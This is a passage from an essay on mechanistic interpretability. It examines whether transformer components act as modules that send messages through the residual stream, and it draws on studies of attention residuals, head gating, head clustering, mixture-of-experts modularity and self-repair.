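Messages that share a channel can interfere with one another. The final stream in GPT-2 small is a sum of 157 vectors. Suppose that each has length one, that a reader's weights line up perfectly with one of them, and that the other 156 point in random directions. The wanted vector contributes 1 to the reader's input. Each of the others contributes about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, with a random sign, so their total is typically around

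$$\sqrt{\frac{156}{768}} \approx 0.45$$

in one direction or the other. The reader would get a usable but noisy signal. Real writes are neither random nor equally long, and the many avoidant pairs in trained models suggest that training keeps some of them out of each other's way. Even so, separability is a matter of degree here, whereas a module in Goyal and colleagues' design stores its state in numbers that no other module overwrites.

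Activations come closer to meeting the condition of a stable code. A downstream component's weights are the same on every input, so a given vector always makes the same direct contribution to what the component receives, apart from the scaling that normalisation applies. In GPT-2 small, for example, the position signal worked the same way whichever names were in the prompt.

But the code is stable only for a particular reader. In the two-number network, reader A got 3 from the activation (4, 2), reader B got 1 and reader C got 4. The vector doesn't deliver the same content to all of them, and the components don't need the common representations that a global workspace requires. In a LessWrong post, Nina, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, treats each head or MLP as a channel that processes some of the information in a shared state and ignores the rest. Nina therefore proposes finding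 a separate set of directions for each component, chosen to explain that component's output, rather than one set for the whole stream.

### Giving earlier outputs an address

Some of these failures come from the plain sum in the residual stream, and a recent change to the transformer removes it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each part of the network choose how much to take from every earlier part. If $s_0$ is the embedding and $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts so far, the next part receives

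$$\tilde{h} = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot \bar{s}_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot \bar{s}_j}}$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is $s_i$ after normalisation and $q$ is a query that the receiving part learns. A standard transformer gives every earlier output a weight of one. Here the weights vary with the input, and anyone can read them off while the model runs. Chen and colleagues built the method into a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and it improved performance on every task they evaluated.

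Layer 30 can now select the output of layer 3, so senders have addresses, but each sender is still a large unit. A model with 12 layers has 25 sources, and each attention source combines the outputs of all the heads in its layer. Block Attention Residuals, the usual version for large models, forms each source by summing the outputs of several layers.

Luo and colleagues point out that a single query also makes every dimension of the stream take the same mixture of sources. They split the query into several, each with its own weights for one slice of the stream. In models with 350 million parameters, the loss was 2.997 for a standard transformer, 2.876 with a single query and 2.848 with eight. At one billion parameters, the extra queries lowered the loss only from 2.759 to 2.754, and using 16 raised it to 2.825. The separate queries learned to draw on different layers, which supports the idea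 that different parts of the stream carry different content.

The weights $\alpha_i$ may not show how much information each module sends to another. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether they do in a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with Block Attention Residuals. The model read a list of keys and values and had to pick the value for one key from four options. Javadov removed one group of sources at a time, scaled up the remaining weights to keep their sum at one, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer.

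| Source | Attention parts: weight / fall | MLP parts: weight / fall |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 / 0.13 | 0.228 / 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 / 1.89 | 0.083 / −0.19 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.099 / 0.02 | 0.085 / 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 / 2.44 | 0.603 / 1.25 |

The MLPs gave the current block over twice as much weight as the embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current block. Nearly all of the damage from removing the embedding came from the early layers. The most recent finished block received up to a tenth of the weight, but removing it made almost no difference. A source's weight only partly determines its effect, since its vector may be short or lie mostly in the null space of the module that reads it.

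Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same architecture with a fixed schedule of weights. This produced a similarly neat table, with 84% of the weight on the current block, but the weights reflected the schedule and nothing the model had learned. The study covers one trained model on one artificial task, which the model got right only 54% of the time. When a source is removed, scaling up the remaining weights also changes the input further. Still, the result shows that seeing how a model routes messages isn't enough to determine which messages matter.

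Separate channels don't guarantee separate content either. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, studied search models with two or four parallel residual streams. The models learned how much each component reads from and writes to each stream. The streams stayed very similar throughout the network when they all served the same goals. They diverged only in the final layers, when half had to support matching by exact words and the other half matching by meaning. The specialised models also searched slightly better, and they kept this advantage when the researchers blocked direct mixing between streams, so it came from what the components read and wrote.

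### Do attention heads form modules?

A module should have a role that doesn't depend much on what the rest of the network is doing. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this for attention heads in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to make the model predict the right answers, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They trained the gates once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0.

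The pressure shows what each head contributes. A head that the task needs keeps a high gate in both cases, a head that interferes with it keeps a low gate in both, and an irrelevant head's gate follows the pressure. Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Task | Heads that helped in all ten runs | Heads that helped in at least one run |
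|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

The model was the same in every run, so the differences show that many different sets of heads are enough for the task. For example, if either of two heads can do a job, each looks irrelevant when the other is on and necessary when it is off, so neither has a fixed role independent of the other.

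Training the gates may find a combination of heads that works but that the intact model never relies on. The differences between runs are therefore evidence against heads having fixed roles under ablation, but weaker evidence about which heads the intact model uses.

Nam and colleagues also found some separation. They used five tasks to train gates to make one model fail when it had to infer a task from examples but succeed when it had written instructions, then tested the gates on a sixth task. Performance from examples fell to zero, while performance from instructions often stayed close to normal. The separation was uneven. When the task was turning singular words into plurals, accuracy from instructions dropped from 98% to 21%. When they trained the gates to do the reverse, preserving performance from examples rather than instructions, accuracy from examples dropped only from 98% to 92%.

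The modules may be groups of attention heads. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, looked for groups whose members tend to focus sharply on the same inputs. For each head and input, Xu recorded whether the largest attention weight was above or below that head's median, then clustered heads whose highs and lows tended to coincide. Xu then tested whether zeroing a group did more damage than zeroing random sets of heads of the same size.

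Two of the models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, are dense, meaning every token passes through all of the weights. The third, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLPs called experts and sends each token to a few of them.

| Model and text | Heads in group | Change in loss: group | Change in loss: random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
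| Pythia, repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text, selected inputs | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, natural text, other inputs | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts all four tests on dense models as passes, one of them weak. The clearest pass is OLMo on natural text, where removing the group cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. The tests on repeated sequences are less informative because the models were barely doing the task whose circuit the test was meant to find. OLMo was right only 1% of the time before any ablation, and both models' losses were above 9 nats. Each comparison also used only five random sets.

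In OLMoE, clustering at first found no groups of heads on natural text. Xu then sorted the inputs by which experts they used, and one of the four sets showed a much stronger pattern than random sorting produced. But removing the resulting group improved the model's predictions, most of all on inputs where the pattern had not appeared. Heads that act together may therefore share a cause without performing a function together. This test covered only one mixture-of-experts model and one way of finding groups, so it doesn't show that such models lack modules.

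Experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate by design, but Salomone (2026) found that only one of six families of experts in Command A+, the family for Arabic, was clearly a module. The study, *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, fixed the families and criteria before testing the 218-billion-parameter model. Three families met a looser criterion, but one of these passed by 0.002 and another family missed by 0.009. The same method recovered a known modular structure in a different model, so it can detect modules.

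Xu's results from earlier stages of training bear on messages as well as modules. Early in Pythia's training, the heads that would become previous-token heads already attended strongly to the previous token, yet ablating them did no harm. In OLMo, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token reduced accuracy even before they began attending to it. An attention pattern is the most visible sign that one position is sending something to another, but in these cases it did not show whether a head had a function.

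### When other components make up for a loss

Other components can make up for a missing sender in two ways. In the first, several components were already sending the same information, so those that remain are enough. In the second, called self-repair, other components change what they write in response to the loss, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small.

A group of neurons described in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) seems to work in the former way. Its six neurons, which are in different layers, help the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six changed the predictions drastically (median Kullback–Leibler divergence 4.99). Of the 86,016 neurons in the layers concerned, keeping only these six and four others that are always active largely preserved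 the predictions. Yet removing any one of the six did almost no damage. The paper calls this "redundant voting".

Xu reports what looks like self-repair in Pythia on natural text. Removing the nine heads lowered the score of the right token by 3.00 on average, but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu infers that later layers partly rebuilt what the heads had provided. The numbers don't require this. If $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, the loss is

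$$\log \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_{\text{right}}$$

If the right token's score fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. This would happen if every token's score fell by about 3, which would leave the probabilities unchanged and give later layers nothing to repair. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads mattered. To show that later layers compensated, one would have to compare what those layers write with and without the nine heads.

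Both kinds of backup are a problem for the everyday picture of messages, because removing one voter doesn't show what its signal was for, and removing a head that has a backup changes the network under study.

### What the comparison has predicted

Defenders of the comparison can accept all of this. Their view only requires that treating components as senders and readers lets us predict which interventions will matter, including some we could not predict from a list of features.

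In at least two cases, researchers have used connections in the weights to find parts of GPT-2 small that affect its computation: the 30-head community and the position signal. Fixing the community's outputs disrupted copying, and varying the position signal redirected a name mover head's attention. Intervening on random heads had much smaller effects.

There is also evidence for separable content, but it comes from features rather than heads. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups sparse autoencoder features that are active together. Some groups represent concepts, such as a country, and others represent relations, such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways. Strengthening a concept group and a relation group together produced an answer that combined the two, as expected if later components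 can read each separately.

Nam and colleagues' scores also correctly predicted the effects of removing heads. Removing heads scored as helpful made the right answer less likely, removing harmful ones made it more likely, and removing irrelevant ones changed little. Some of this success is to be expected, because the scores come from training gates on the same tasks. It is more impressive that heads other researchers had identified by patching also tended to get high scores for helping.

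Results so far do not support the comparison's predictions that depend on modules. Nam and colleagues' runs did not keep selecting the same heads, as they should have if heads were modules with fixed roles. If heads that are active together formed a working unit, removing Xu's group from OLMoE should have harmed the model, but it did not. Javadov's model should also have lost the most performance without the sources it weighted most heavily if the amount of traffic showed how important a message was, and this did not happen either.

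The successful predictions also fit the comparison with program memory, as long as we track which instructions read which variables. Path patching could help to distinguish message passing from program memory. An experimenter could hide a single write from one later component at a time, then from every pair, in case one component compensates for another. If hiding the write from one or two readers had nearly the same effect as deleting it, it would be reasonable to call it a message to those readers. If the effect were spread over dozens of readers, the write would be more like a value in memory.
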